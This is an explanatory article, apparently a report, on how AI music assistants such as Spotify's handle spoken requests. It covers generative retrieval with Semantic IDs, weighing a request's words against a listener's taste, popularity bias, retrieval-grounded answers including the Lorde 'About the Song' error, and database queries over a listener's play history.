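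For dates, language and other stored facts, a filter on the catalogue metadata is simpler and more precise. The filter depends on accurate metadata, though, and a remastered 1970s album may carry the date of the remaster. It makes sense to use ordinary code for the exact conditions and embeddings for the vague ones. *Text2Playlist* describes a mixture of this kind in Deezer's playlist generator, which combines details extracted from the query, several sources of metadata, language models and Deezer's existing recommender.

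### Codes instead of titles

In **generative retrieval**, a model reads the request and writes a track's code as it would write a word. *Text2Tracks* (Palumbo, Penha and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system built at Spotify, where Palumbo also worked on the search router.

They trained Flan-T5, a small open language model, on about a million examples, each pairing a playlist title with a track from that playlist. Long titles such as "chill lofi vibes to focus" stood in for requests. The data covered about 75,000 titles and 500,000 tracks. They tested the model on 513 titles of playlists by professional music editors, with an average of about five correct tracks per title.

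The main question was what the code should look like. The table shows the average number of correct tracks in the model's first ten.

| How the model writes a track | Right tracks in the first ten |
|---|---|
| A random number | 0.140 |
| Semantic ID based on playlist titles | 0.180 |
| Artist and title in words | 0.182 |
| A number for the artist, then one for the track | 0.185 |
| The same, with a single token for each of the top 50,000 artists | 0.239 |
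| Semantic ID based on which tracks share playlists | 0.270 |

The software makes a Semantic ID from a track's embedding. It learns a dictionary of basic patterns, describes each track as a mixture of a few of them, and lists those few from strongest to weakest, which gives an ID such as 0, 2, 3. Tracks whose IDs begin with the same numbers are usually alike, so the model can choose a broad area of music first and then narrow it down.

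The best codes scored 48% higher than artist names and titles, and the model needed three steps to write one instead of about 15. The higher score came from the codes' information about which tracks people put in playlists together, not from their shortness, since the Semantic IDs based on playlist titles did no better than plain words.

The largest gain reported in Text2Tracks, 127% over the best embedding search (0.270 against 0.119), comes partly from extra data. The embedding search represented each track only by the titles of the playlists it appeared in. Semantic IDs based on those same titles scored 0.180, about 51% better than the embedding search, which is the fairer measure of what generating codes achieved. The rise from 0.180 to 0.270 came from data on shared playlists that the embedding search did not have. JAM shows that an embedding system can use listening patterns too.

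The comparison with titles has a similar limit, because the titles also came from the small Flan-T5. A larger model trained on more writing about music would probably name better songs. Even the best score, 0.270, means only about one right track for every four lists of ten, though this test also counts only particular songs as right.

The model has to learn each track's code in training, so its main weakness is that it won't reliably suggest songs added to the catalogue later. Codes based on shared playlists make this worse, because a brand-new song isn't in any playlists yet.

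Spotify's podcast team chose differently for this reason. D'Amico, De Nadai and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify*, describe GLIDE, a model that recommends podcast episodes. It computes each code from the episode's title and description, so a new episode has a code immediately. The calculation works like giving directions in four steps of increasing detail:

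- Start with the episode's embedding, find the nearest of 256 reference points and write down its number.
- Subtract that reference point from the embedding, which leaves the part it didn't capture.
- Repeat with a new set of 256 points, until the code has four numbers.

This takes only 1,024 new tokens but allows about 4.3 billion different codes. The team first trained the model to translate codes into descriptions and descriptions into codes, so that the codes would have some meaning before the model made recommendations.

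Songs have much less descriptive text than podcast episodes, so the same solution won't work for them without changes. Codes based on the audio might help, but they could lose information from shared playlists.

A code can be wrong, just as a title can. Some combinations of numbers don't match anything in the catalogue, but software can discard these before the listener notices. GLIDE avoids many errors by keeping 30 partly written codes at once instead of choosing only the most likely number at each step. When the team tried choosing only the most likely number, the share of suitable episodes GLIDE found fell by 27%. The first two numbers were usually reasonable, and most of the drop came from errors in the finer ones.

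In a live trial on Spotify's home screen, GLIDE increased listening to podcasts that people had never played before by 14.3%. It was one of several systems that proposed episodes, which Spotify's usual ranking software then put in order. This arrangement would suit music too, because another method may supply new songs that one misses.

### Weighing the words against the taste

However the system finds its candidates, it has to decide how much a track's fit to the request should count against its fit to the listener. A simple way is to score both from 0 to 1 and combine them, with a weight w for the words:

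**score = w × fit to the words + (1 − w) × fit to taste**

The following example and its scores are invented. The listener plays mostly hip-hop and has asked for "something dreamy for a late train ride".

| Track | Fit to the words | Fit to taste | Score if words count 80% | Score if words count 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: dream pop by an unfamiliar band | 0.90 | 0.30 | **0.78** (1st) | 0.48 (4th) |
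| B: hazy, slow hip-hop | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.66 (3rd) | **0.81** (1st) |
| C: quiet electronic piece | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 (2nd) | 0.59 (3rd) |
| D: loud hit by a favourite rapper | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.34 (4th) | 0.69 (2nd) |

When the words make up 80% of the score, the listener gets dream pop, which is what they literally asked for. At 30%, the hazy hip-hop comes first, which might be an excellent choice, but the loud hit comes second and ruins the mood. Track A ranks above track B only when the words count for more than two-thirds of the score.

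JAM contains a version of this sum. It scores a track by multiplying the numbers in two embeddings pair by pair and adding up the results, an operation called the dot product. Because of how multiplication works, the score splits into two parts:

**(u + q) · t = u · t + q · t**

The first part measures fit to taste and the second fit to the words. JAM has no separate w. Training sets the size of the numbers in u and q, and larger numbers in either one give its part more influence. In the best version, the request also changes t, so the two parts are not fully separate.

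No single weighting of words and taste suits every request. "Play something I like" gives the system almost nothing to go on except taste, while someone who asks for Mongolian throat singing probably wants it even if they have never played any. Exact conditions should be kept out of the weighted score. If a listener says "no explicit lyrics", explicit songs must stay out of the queue, however high their taste scores.

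Requests for unfamiliar music need special care because the most obvious evidence of a person's taste is what they have already played. GLIDE's prompt includes a single word, "familiar" or "unfamiliar", that tells it which kind of podcast to recommend. D'Amico and colleagues report that GLIDE, when set to "unfamiliar", found 11.8% more of the podcasts that people later played for the first time than a version trained without this word. A music assistant could do something similar for "Play some artists I haven't heard before", then use ordinary code to remove any artist in the listener's history.

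### Spotify's Large Taste Model

Spotify's main source of information about what people like is called the Large Taste Model. The company presented it to investors in May 2026, and Axios' *Spotify bets on taste as differentiator in the AI era* (2026) reported that Spotify expects the model to help make it much more profitable. On the second-quarter earnings call, co-chief executive Alex Norström said the model learns from 3.4 trillion events that users generate every day.

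Spotify had 777 million monthly users at the time, so this comes to about 4,400 events per person per day, even if all of them opened the app daily. An "event" must be something much smaller than playing a song, perhaps every tap, skip and item on the screen. The figure indicates how much data Spotify collects, but not how much of it reflects listeners' taste.

On the same call, Gustav Söderström described the model's effects (Spotify, 2026). It had been running autoplay, which plays similar music after an album or playlist ends, for two months. People were using Spotify on more days, listening to autoplay for longer, saving more tracks and abandoning autoplay less often. In what he called "our chat experiences", listening minutes were up by "double digits", and active days and saves had also risen.

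Söderström gave no exact figures for these favorable results and didn't say what the comparison was. A rise in minutes could come from better recommendations or from other changes to the app in the same months. Talk to Spotify had only launched in mid-July, so the results for chat probably come mostly from older features.

Söderström also called the model a "taste LLM" that "no competitor can buy". The name suggests that it works like a language model, perhaps learning to predict a person's next track as a language model predicts the next word, but Spotify hasn't published the design. The claim about competitors is clearer, since another company can license a language model but not years of Spotify listening data.

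Spotify has revealed more about another way of representing taste, which uses written profiles. *Textual User Taste* (Damianou, 2026) describes a system that generates a profile for each listener from their behaviour, the metadata of what they play and, if they choose to give it, their own feedback. Spotify has deployed these profiles to millions of users. Listeners can read and correct them, and a language model can use them directly, whereas an embedding is just a list of numbers to both.

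Adding the profiles to the usual embeddings raised accuracy by 0.6% in a test of predicting future tracks and by 2.2% in ranking search results. These gains are small, and Damianou presents the profiles as a way to supplement embeddings, not replace them. The profiles worked well when people asked for more of something but had trouble with negation and short-term changes. A request for "no more Christmas songs" in January could run into both problems.

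Research on shopping and books suggests why the gains are small. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues gave a language model people's past reviews and descriptions of items from Amazon and Goodreads, and had it predict what those people would choose. It did about as well as a traditional recommender trained on roughly a million interactions. A review is more informative than a click because it explains the choice. Spotify has far more than a million interactions, so its embeddings already capture most of what a written profile could add for a regular listener. A profile should help more with new subscribers, who can describe what they like before they have played much.

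### How Prompted Playlist combines taste and general knowledge

Prompted Playlist is the closest thing Spotify has to a working example of this. According to Platformer, it combines years of a person's listening data with the world knowledge of chatbots. Molly Holder, Spotify's head of personalisation, told Platformer that users constantly ask for more control.

One of Söderström's suggested prompts asks for music from the year's biggest films and most-discussed TV shows that matches the listener's taste. The system needs to identify those films and shows, which it can't do from listening history alone. It then needs to find their music in the catalogue and rank it using information about the listener, because a language model can't determine from its training whether this person likes orchestral scores. Spotify hasn't published the exact steps.

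A model that relied only on its training data would also miss the most recent films. The AI Economy's *Prompted Playlist Is Spotify’s Bet on More Intentional Music Discovery* reports that Spotify uses real-time information about trends, charts and culture as well as the user's listening history. This removes much of the problem, as long as the system looks things up when it should.

Platformer's writer asked for songs they had played at least 20 times but not in the past two months, a request that depends far less on culture. Spotify produced a playlist within a minute or two, and it seemed to have used more than a decade of listening data. A request like this mainly requires counting plays and comparing dates, which database software does reliably but an embedding search would do very badly.

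The playlist's main flaw was that it included about half of *Carrie & Lowell* by Sufjan Stevens, which the writer had once fallen asleep to almost every night for a year. The songs met the conditions, but play counts don't show whether an album is a favourite or a sleeping aid, and any model that learns taste from plays will have the same difficulty. The writer fixed the playlist by adding instructions not to repeat albums and to put the songs in a good order instead of ranking them by play count.

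### Do these systems favour famous artists?

Musicians have reason to worry that assistants that choose songs will favor famous artists. People write far more about those artists, so a language model has many more chances to learn their names. A listener who asks for "something dreamy" with no artist in mind is also unlikely to notice that a lesser-known band would have fitted just as well.

Recent studies show that the systems favour popular music at more than one stage. Palumbo and colleagues say that Text2Tracks is more likely to generate popular artists and tracks because they appear more often in its training data, and they regard this as one of its strengths. When asked for "Christmas Hits", it returned the most iconic holiday songs, while other systems returned songs that fit the theme but that fewer people would call hits.

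Favoring popular songs makes sense when a listener asks for "hits", but a request for "something dreamy" gives no reason to do so. The model has no separate setting for popularity, so it favors popular songs for both requests.

Ties add to the effect. When several tracks share a Semantic ID, Text2Tracks puts the most popular first. GLIDE also breaks ties by popularity, which D'Amico and colleagues defend as a rough guide to quality among episodes that are otherwise almost identical. The rule is practical, but the less popular item loses every tie and so falls further behind in plays before the next one.

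Training material can further narrow the range of tracks a model recommends. Tencent's team based the training conversations in *WeMusic-Agent* on the 140,000 most popular tracks on WeChat Listen, which would be little more than 0.1% of a catalogue the size of Deezer's. The model learned about other songs from text about music, but it was trained to recommend using the popular ones.

Systems can score well on standard tests by recommending popular items. In Melchiorre and colleagues' experiment, a list of the most popular tracks, the same for everyone, scored 0.073, about two-thirds of the score of the system that used each listener's taste but ignored the request. Popular songs are in a lot of playlists, so a system that guesses them will often be right. Spotify's podcast team had this problem when choosing between two versions of GLIDE. One version found more of the episodes that people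 had played, but it did so by recommending more popular episodes. Human reviewers and a language model judge both preferred the other version because its recommendations matched people's interests better.

When training GLIDE, the team limits how many examples any one episode can contribute, so that a huge hit can't dominate. It gives extra weight to plays that began with a random or exploratory recommendation, since those depend less on what Spotify had already been promoting. It also takes examples from different parts of the app, which makes it harder for one screen's recommendations to reinforce themselves.

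Text2Tracks has a setting that penalises lists whose codes are too similar. Raising the penalty always increased the variety of artists. Accuracy also rose at first, peaking at a moderate penalty of about 0.25. Beyond that, raising the penalty further increased variety but lowered accuracy. The variety measure only counts how evenly a list spreads over different artists, so a list of ten different superstars would score very well even though it included no lesser-known artists.

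GLIDE's 14.3% increase covers podcasts that were new to the listener, which could include very popular ones. Neither study measured how much listening moved from well-known creators to little-known ones. There is good evidence that these systems lean towards popular items and that developers can reduce this, but it doesn't show whether a music assistant would concentrate listening more than the playlists and recommenders people already use.

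Listeners can find lesser-known music by asking for it. Hypebot notes that Prompted Playlist responds to requests for "deeper cuts" by adding newer and less obvious music, although this doesn't guarantee artists fair exposure. It mostly helps artists reach listeners who think to ask, while Spotify's default settings determine how often everyone else hears unknown bands.

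## Answering questions about music, podcasts and books

Whether a song suits the mood is a matter of opinion, but a question about its release date has a correct answer, and the person asking is unlikely to notice if the assistant gets it wrong. To avoid such mistakes, an assistant needs grounding, which means basing its answer on a source it has looked up and not only on what the language model learned in training. The right source depends on the question.

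### What a correct answer needs

Apart from questions about a listener's own plays, which require private records, Spotify's examples call for five kinds of source.

| Question | What should ground the answer | A likely error |
|---|---|---|
| "When was this album released?" | The catalogue's date for the original edition | Giving a reissue's date as the original |
| "What genre is this?" | Genre labels, and who applied them | Presenting one label as settled fact |
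| "What is the inspiration behind Dua Lipa's Radical Optimism?" | Interviews with the artist | Presenting a critic's theory as the artist's |
| "What other podcasts has this guest been on?" | Records linking a person to episodes | Missing episodes, or mixing up two people |
| "When was the Odyssey written?" | A reference work | Giving an exact year that nobody knows |

Release dates are easy to look up, but the stored date may belong to a later edition, such as a remaster. Fleetwood Mac's *Rumours* came out in 1977, and an assistant could mislead the listener by correctly copying the date of a later edition. A song can also have a different release date from its album. Dua Lipa released "Houdini" as a single in November 2023, about six months before its album, *Radical Optimism*.

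A song's genre depends partly on how finely music is divided into categories, so no database can settle it. In *MUST-RAG*, Kwon, Doh and Nam (2025) merged the 300 most common genre labels in their data on musicians into 20. A song labelled "nu-disco" in one scheme may be "pop" in another, so the assistant could reasonably give more than one label.

The artist is usually the best source on what inspired an album. Before *Radical Optimism* came out, Lipa talked about exploring the history of psychedelia, trip hop and Britpop, but many critics heard mostly dance-pop. An assistant that blended these accounts could present a critic's opinion as Lipa's intention, which it can avoid by saying who made each claim.

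To answer a question about a podcast guest, a program has to link the episodes that guest appeared in. Episode titles and descriptions often contain guests' names as ordinary text, so the program has to work out whether each mention of "Chris Evans" refers to the actor or the British broadcaster. If it misses an episode, the listener sees a shorter list and has no reason to suspect that one is missing. A listener who asks "What other books has this author written?" could mean all the author's books or only those on Spotify.

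Links between artists and music can be wrong too. Music Week's *Spotify rolls out Artist Profile Protection tool to all artists* reports that music ends up on the wrong artist's page because of metadata errors, shared names or deliberate impersonation. Spotify extended the tool to every artist in November 2026, and it lets them remove music that isn't theirs. But by default a release goes live unless the artist acts, and until then an assistant could list an impostor's song among the artist's work.

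Scholars usually date the *Odyssey* to around the eighth or seventh century BC. A catalogue would be the wrong source for this date, because the date it gives for an audiobook is probably the recording date.

Spotify's other question about the poem, "Where does the Cyclops first appear in The Odyssey?", has two defensible answers. Zeus mentions the Cyclops in Book 1, and Odysseus describes the encounter in Book 9. A search for the word "Cyclops" would find the mention in Book 1, but a listener who wants to hear the scene needs Book 9, preferably with a timestamp.

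### How retrieval-augmented answering works

Developers commonly ground answers with **retrieval-augmented generation**. The software finds relevant text and gives it to the language model along with the question. Kwon and colleagues, at the South Korean university KAIST, compare this to an open-book exam. Their system for music questions works in three steps:

- **Index.** The team collected about 31,000 Wikipedia pages on music and split them into some 629,000 passages of up to 128 tokens each. Neighbouring passages overlap by 10%, which makes it less likely that a split will separate a fact from the words that explain it.
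- **Retrieve.** When a question arrives, the software scores the passages against it and keeps the best eight.
- **Generate.** The language model receives the question and those passages, then writes the answer one token at a time.

The software can score passages by matching words, using the BM25 method, or by comparing embeddings. For the second method, let E(q) be the question's embedding and E(p) a passage's. The score is then:

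**similarity = (E(q) · E(p)) / (‖E(q)‖ × ‖E(p)‖)**

The top line is the dot product of the two embeddings, and the bottom line is the product of their lengths. Dividing by the lengths makes the score depend only on the embeddings' directions, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when they point the same way.

The last step changes what the model uses to choose each token:

- **Without retrieval:** P(next token | question, answer so far)
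- **With retrieval:** P(next token | question, passages, answer so far)

The passages make the model more likely to give an answer that agrees with them, but they don't guarantee it. The model can misread a passage or use something it learned in training instead.

The search can also return the wrong passage. The band Weezer has released six albums called *Weezer*, so a question about when "Weezer" came out matches all of them. For a question about "this album", looking up the album by its identifying code in the catalogue is safer than a text search, because the app can already identify what is playing.

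### How much looking things up helps

To measure the benefit, the KAIST team created a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about 500 musicians, with four options each (Kwon, Doh and Nam, 2025, *ArtistMus*). OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the questions from sections of the musicians' Wikipedia pages, and people did the final checks.

Each musician has one factual question, such as what vocal range the Swedish singer Robyn has, and one contextual question, such as how her approach changed on the album *Honey*. The table gives the percentage of right answers. In the "best passages" columns, a second program reranked the search results before the model received them.

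| Model | Facts, from memory | Facts, with retrieval | Facts, best passages | Context, from memory | Context, best passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.4 | 93.0 | 95.4 | 93.0 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4 | 86.6 | 94.2 | 93.2 | 91.0 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 39.0 | 85.4 | 92.2 | 84.8 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 35.0 | 84.8 | 91.8 | 85.8 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 30.6 | 70.0 | 75.8 | 75.2 | 87.2 |

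On factual questions, the smallest Qwen model with the best passages beat GPT-4o answering from memory. Guessing also inflates the scores from memory, since picking at random among four options gets 25%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its score is k + 0.25(1 − k). By that formula, GPT-4o knew about 57% of the facts and Llama about 19%. Guessing right would be much harder when a listener asks an open question, with no options to choose from.

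The contextual scores are a weaker measure of the models' knowledge. Many of these questions call for an answer "according to the text", yet GPT-4o got 93% right without seeing any text, probably because the wrong options were easy to rule out.

Training the model on the facts helped much less than letting it look them up. *MUST-RAG* trained Llama on 8,000 questions and answers, and its factual score rose from 39% to 40%, while its contextual score fell by about 5.5 percentage points. Even on musicians in the training data, it got only 41.2% of the facts right.

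Most of the remaining errors with retrieval came from the search. When Kwon and colleagues gave Llama the exact passage containing the answer, it got 97.8% of the facts right, compared with 82.2% when it used BM25's results. Searching by embedding gave only 58.2%, because the questions depend on the names of artists and albums. Word matching is better at telling names apart than embeddings, which are useful for requests such as "something dreamy".

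The test overstates the benefit of retrieval, though, because its questions came from the same Wikipedia pages that the system searched, so the answer was always in the collection. The team also tried TrustMus, a set of 400 questions based on the *Grove* music dictionary, such as what year Amalarius of Metz died. On these, retrieval raised Llama's score only from 35.8% to 40.8%, well below the 53% that GPT-4o scored without retrieval. On the 100 questions about people, retrieval lowered Llama's score from 36% to 33%, a difference small enough to be chance.

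With reranking and about five times as many passages, Kwon and colleagues got the same size of Llama model only slightly higher, to 43% on TrustMus. Searching general Wikipedia instead of music pages lowered accuracy on the ArtistMus questions by about six points and made answers slower. Accuracy seems to depend most on whether the collection contains the answer and how many irrelevant pages it also contains.

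Less famous artists are a particular worry because both a search and a model's memory have less information about them to draw on. ArtistMus includes 500 musicians from 163 countries or regions, chosen to favour places that Wikipedia covers thinly, such as Mauritius and Azerbaijan. That may explain some of the low scores when models answered from memory. But the results don't compare famous artists with obscure ones, so the size of any gap is unknown.

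Every musician in the test also has a Wikipedia page with a fairly long section. A new local band may have no page to retrieve. Kwon and colleagues warn that their system may still give wrong information about artists with little documentation.

All these models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, which probably remember more about music.

### About the Song and Lorde's correction

About the Song is an example of how a grounded answer can go wrong. The feature adds short cards about the current song to the Now Playing view. Spotify launched it in beta on 6 February 2026, according to Android Authority's *Spotify just added a new feature to spare you Googling your tracks* (2026). Spotify's *Introducing About the Song* describes the text as summaries of third-party sources. These include publications such as *Variety* and *TIME*, according to 9to5Mac's *New Spotify experiment tells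 the backstory of the songs you’re listening to*.

On 16 July 2026, two days after Talk to Spotify launched, the New Zealand singer Lorde posted a card about her song "Current Affairs" on Instagram. It described her on tour "stripping down to underwear while a dancer pours water over her stomach" during the song. Lorde wrote that this was inaccurate because she did that during a different song. That song was "GRWM", according to mxdwn's *Lorde Condemns Spotify’s New AI-Generated Song Summary Feature* (2026), which cites Pitchfork.

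The card repeated a claim from the concert review it cited, so the AI had not made it up. The Music's *Live Review* (2026), which covers a Brisbane show, says that a dancer poured water on Lorde's stomach during "Current Affairs" and that she introduced the song by saying "I thought of this song in the shower".

The reviewer may have matched the scene to the wrong song. Noise11's *Lorde Delivers Ultrasound World Tour Revelation At Rod Laver Arena* (2026) includes a set list from the same tour, with only one song between "Current Affairs" and "GRWM".

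The card also seems to have combined two moments from the Brisbane review, which mentions the underwear earlier, without connecting it to "Current Affairs". The card may still be right about this, since *Lorde’s sweaty, sublime, superstar return to Christchurch* (Casey, 2026) describes her dropping her jeans during that song. Checking a summary against its source therefore doesn't always show whether the summary is true.

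MusicRadar's *Hey Spotify, I’m going to go out on a limb*, which covers the mistake, wrongly calls Lorde's 2025 album *Ultrasound*. The album is *Virgin*, and *Ultrasound* is the name of the tour. An AI that summarised this article could easily repeat the wrong title to listeners.

Spotify removed the disputed text but kept information from other sources, MusicRadar reports. TechRadar's *Pop singer Lorde slammed Spotify’s AI ‘About the Song’ feature* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "when something's off, we move fast to fix it". A fix depends on somebody noticing the error. Artists and listeners can send feedback from the card, but a little-known band's complaint won't get press coverage.

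Checking claims against a second source before publishing a card would catch more errors, but many songs won't have a second source. Spotify also hasn't explained how it chooses its sources, as PPC Land's *Spotify brings music storytelling directly into your listening feed with new feature* noted at launch.

Lorde also argued that attaching an AI-generated meaning to a song limits listeners' freedom to interpret it, and asked Spotify to let artists opt out. Better sources wouldn't answer this objection. It could also apply to Talk to Spotify, but less strongly, because listeners see an explanation there only if they ask for one.

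### Questions about a podcast episode

Spotify (2026) announced a feature on 21 May that answers questions about podcasts, saying that listeners could ask it to clarify a concept, explore something mentioned in the episode or recommend related shows. The system draws on the episode's transcript, according to TecnoAndroid's *Spotify lancia l'AI che risponde alle domande sui podcast in tempo reale* (2026). Listeners can also ask where a topic comes up and jump to that point.

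A transcript supports some of these answers much better than others. If a guest on an economics show mentions quantitative easing, the transcript shows what the guest said about it but may not define the term. In that case the model has to supply a definition from memory or another source, and the listener can't easily check that part of the answer by replaying the episode.

The best way to use the transcript also depends on the question. A few retrieved passages should be enough to answer "What did she say about interest rates?", but a summary needs the whole episode. "Did they ever mention inflation?" does too, because a search that misses the right passage could lead the model to say no. A two-hour conversation is roughly 20,000 words, which current models can process at once, though this costs more than using a few passages.

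Transcripts also contain mistakes. According to TechRadar's *Spotify will now automatically transcribe your favorite podcasts as you listen*, Spotify produces them automatically, so unusual names can come out wrong, as they do in spoken requests. If the transcript doesn't separate the speakers, the system could mistake a host's challenge for the guest's opinion. TecnoAndroid also points to problems with sarcasm and people talking over each other. If a comedian jokes about a fake news story in a serious voice, the system might report the joke as fact.

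Even a perfect transcript shows only what somebody said. "The guest said the album sold ten million copies" can be a correct answer about the episode even if the sales figure is wrong. If the assistant leaves out "the guest said", it presents the guest's claim as fact.

### Sources and warnings in Talk to Spotify

Spotify hasn't said whether Talk to Spotify shows listeners the sources for its answers, and neither the launch announcement nor the support page mentions citations. Talk to Spotify may draw on the same articles as About the Song and the same transcripts as the podcast feature, but Spotify hasn't confirmed this.

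Spotify said at launch that "responses won't always be perfect", and the app also warns people about mistakes. Both warnings apply equally to every answer, so they don't help anyone decide whether to trust a release date more than a story about a recording session.

The Decoder expects simple questions to work fine and more complex topics to cause more trouble. That makes sense if the assistant looks up simple facts in the catalogue. If it answers from memory, the ArtistMus results suggest that even simple questions may get wrong answers, since every model in the table did far worse on plain facts than on questions about context. The contextual questions were easy to guess, though, so the results don't show that models answer harder questions reliably.

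By early December 2026, testers don't seem to have published any examples of Talk to Spotify getting a fact wrong. iGeeksBlog's *I tried Spotify’s new AI chatbot* only repeats Spotify's general caution that responses won't always be accurate. The lack of examples is only weak evidence that the answers are good, because the beta is small and a tester has to check a plausible answer to discover that it is wrong.

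### Checking an answer

A listener who wants to rely on an answer can check it in four steps:

1. **Make the question specific.** "When did *Rumours* first come out?" is safer than "When was this released?", because it names the album and asks for the original date.
2. **Ask for the source and open it.** A language model can invent an article, so a source that the listener can't find doesn't count.
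3. **Find the words that support the answer.** They should be about the same song, edition or person. For a podcast, this means playing the relevant moment.
4. **Look for a second source if the answer matters.** It shouldn't simply repeat the first one. For an album's inspiration, an interview with the artist is best.

The water scene on Lorde's card would have passed the third step because the review did place it in "Current Affairs", so only the fourth step could have caught the mistake.

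## Answering questions about a listener's own history

The question "How many times have I played this song?" has an exact answer, but the only full record is Spotify's log of what the account has played. The assistant has to look there, and the listener can't check its answer against an interview or an article.

### Why counting needs a database

Without the log, a language model can only guess how many times a listener has played a song. Few people know whether they have played a song 38 times or 52, so they would have no reason to doubt the number it gives.

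The model only has to work out what the listener is asking, send a tool call to a database and put the number that comes back into a sentence. The database counts the matching rows exactly, in a fraction of a second. Giving the model the whole log to read would be a poor solution. Someone who plays 40 songs a day for ten years creates about 146,000 rows. At perhaps 50 tokens a row, that is more than seven million tokens for one question, and language models can miscount long lists.

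A developer can let the model write its own database queries or give it a few ready-made ones, such as "count the plays of this track between these dates". Model-written SQL often failed in Doh and colleagues' tests, which suggests that ready-made queries are safer. But ready-made queries won't cover requests the developer didn't anticipate, such as "songs I only play on Sundays".

Spotify hasn't published which method Talk to Spotify uses, but the company can clearly search a user's whole history. Two months before the launch, it released Spotify 20, which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Spotify 20 is like Wrapped* (2026) describes as Wrapped for a user's entire time on the app.

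### A log of ten plays

Spotify's *Understanding your data* lists 21 fields that the lifetime streaming history can contain, including when the stream ended, how many milliseconds it lasted, the track's ID, the device and whether the listener skipped to the next song. The invented log below includes only the fields needed here. The listener lives in New York, but the log gives times in UTC, the international reference time, as Spotify's does.

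| Row | Stream ended (UTC) | Song | Time played | Device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 Nov 2023, 20:14 | "Houdini" (single) | 3:05, whole song | Phone |
| 2 | 3 Feb 2024, 09:40 | "Houdini" (single) | 0:12 | Phone |
| 3 | 6 May 2024, 18:22 | "Houdini" (album) | 3:05, whole song | Phone |
| 4 | 15 Jun 2024, 07:55 | "Dreams" | 4:17, whole song | Phone |
| 5 | 20 Jul 2024, 16:10 | "Let It Go" | 3:44, whole song | Kitchen speaker |
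| 6 | 8 Sep 2024, 21:30 | "Africa" | 4:55, whole song | Phone |
| 7 | 1 Jan 2025, 03:15 | "Tití Me Preguntó" | 4:03, whole song | Phone |
| 8 | 12 Mar 2025, 08:05 | "Africa" | 0:08 | Phone |
| 9 | 2 Apr 2025, 17:45 | "Houdini" (album) | 3:05, whole song | Kitchen speaker |
| 10 | 19 Aug 2025, 22:50 | "Houdini" (album) | 1:10 | Phone |

In this example, the single and album versions of "Houdini" have different codes.

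Suppose the album version is playing and the listener asks, "When did I first listen to this song?" The answer comes from the earliest matching row in the database. That row is dated 17 November 2023 if the search treats the two versions as one song, but 6 May 2024, almost six months too late, if it matches only the code of the track that is playing. Even the earlier date is only the first play on this account, and the listener may have heard the song earlier on the radio.

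The play count also depends on how long somebody has to listen before it counts. With a 30-second minimum, the query is:

**plays = number of rows where song = "Houdini" and time played ≥ 30 seconds**

| What counts as a play | Both versions | Album version only |
|---|---|---|
| Any row in the log | 5 | 3 |
| At least 30 seconds | 4 | 3 |
| The whole song | 3 | 2 |

Thirty seconds is a natural choice because Spotify uses it for the stream counts it shows artists, but the company hasn't said whether Talk to Spotify follows the same rule. If somebody else in the household played "Houdini" on the kitchen speaker in row 9, every number in the table falls by one. The answer can be anything from one to five even if the database contains no errors.

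### In 2024 but not 2025

"Play songs I listened to in 2024 but not 2025" calls for a **set difference**, one group of items minus another. Counting every row and treating both versions of "Houdini" as one song gives:

- **2024:** "Houdini", "Dreams", "Let It Go", "Africa"
- **2025:** "Tití Me Preguntó", "Africa", "Houdini"
- **2024 minus 2025:** "Dreams", "Let It Go"

Each row of the next table changes one rule and leaves the others as they were.

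| Change to the rule | What plays |
|---|---|
| None | "Dreams", "Let It Go" |
| Ignore plays under 30 seconds | "Dreams", "Let It Go", "Africa" |
| Treat the two versions as different songs | "Dreams", "Let It Go", "Houdini" (single) |
| Use New York time | "Dreams", "Let It Go", "Tití Me Preguntó" |
| Leave out the kitchen speaker | "Dreams" |

Ignoring short plays makes the list longer, even though the rule is stricter. The listener skipped "Africa" after eight seconds in March 2025, and without that play, the song counts as played only in 2024. The play of "Tití Me Preguntó" moves to the previous year in New York time, because 03:15 UTC on New Year's Day was 22:15 on New Year's Eve there.

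The third change produces the most obvious mistake. The listener played "Houdini" twice in 2025, but only the album version, so the single's code is missing from that year's plays and the single ends up in the queue.

A careful assistant might combine all three rules, ignoring short plays, using local time and leaving out the kitchen speaker. It would then play "Dreams", "Africa" and "Tití Me Preguntó", only one of which is on the first list. The assistant can't ask about every rule before playing music, but it can mention the ones that matter. For example, it can say "You've played it four times, counting both versions and skipping anything under 30 seconds", which takes a few seconds and lets the listener object.

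Leaving out the kitchen speaker is a guess, because the log includes the username and the device but not who was in the room. The subscriber may well have put on "Houdini" while cooking. Separate accounts, which Spotify's Duo and Family plans provide, solve this much better than any query.

A shared account also has a privacy problem. Spotify warns in its privacy policy that other people with access to an account can see the personal data in it. With Talk to Spotify, they can get some of that data by asking one question aloud.

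### When the log is a poor guide

The log itself can be wrong. On Spotify's community forum, a user called thatdutchguy posted a record with no artist, album or track code, so a search for any particular song would miss it. Another user, in *Extended Streaming History with incorrect data*, found more than 3,000 minutes of listening on one phone in a single day, which has only 1,440 minutes. Two forum posts don't show how common such errors are, but they do show that an exact count of the log's rows may not match what someone heard.

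Even when every row is correct, music played at bedtime can distort the picture of someone's taste, as it did for Platformer's writer. In Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023), an employee who worked on recommendations reports that sleep music made up more than 30% of their listening, though they played much livelier music during the day. If that person asked "What genres have I been into recently?", a simple count of plays could easily rank ambient music first. The employee's project led to a control that keeps chosen playlists from influencing recommendations. It would make sense for Talk to Spotify to leave those playlists out when it describes someone's taste but include them when it counts plays.

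A private session keeps plays out of recommendations and Wrapped, but Spotify still logs them, with a field that marks them as private. An assistant that counted these plays would give a more accurate total, but it might also reveal plays the listener had chosen to hide to anyone within earshot.

### What Spotify collects, and why

Talk to Spotify uses the listening log and adds to it, because Spotify also collects what people type and say. Spotify's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the main US document, took effect on 1 July, two weeks before the launch. It classes most of this information as Usage Data and voice recordings as Voice Data. The table shows the uses Spotify lists for each.

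| Information | Category | Training models | Advertising | How long Spotify keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening history | Usage Data | Yes | Yes | Life of the account |
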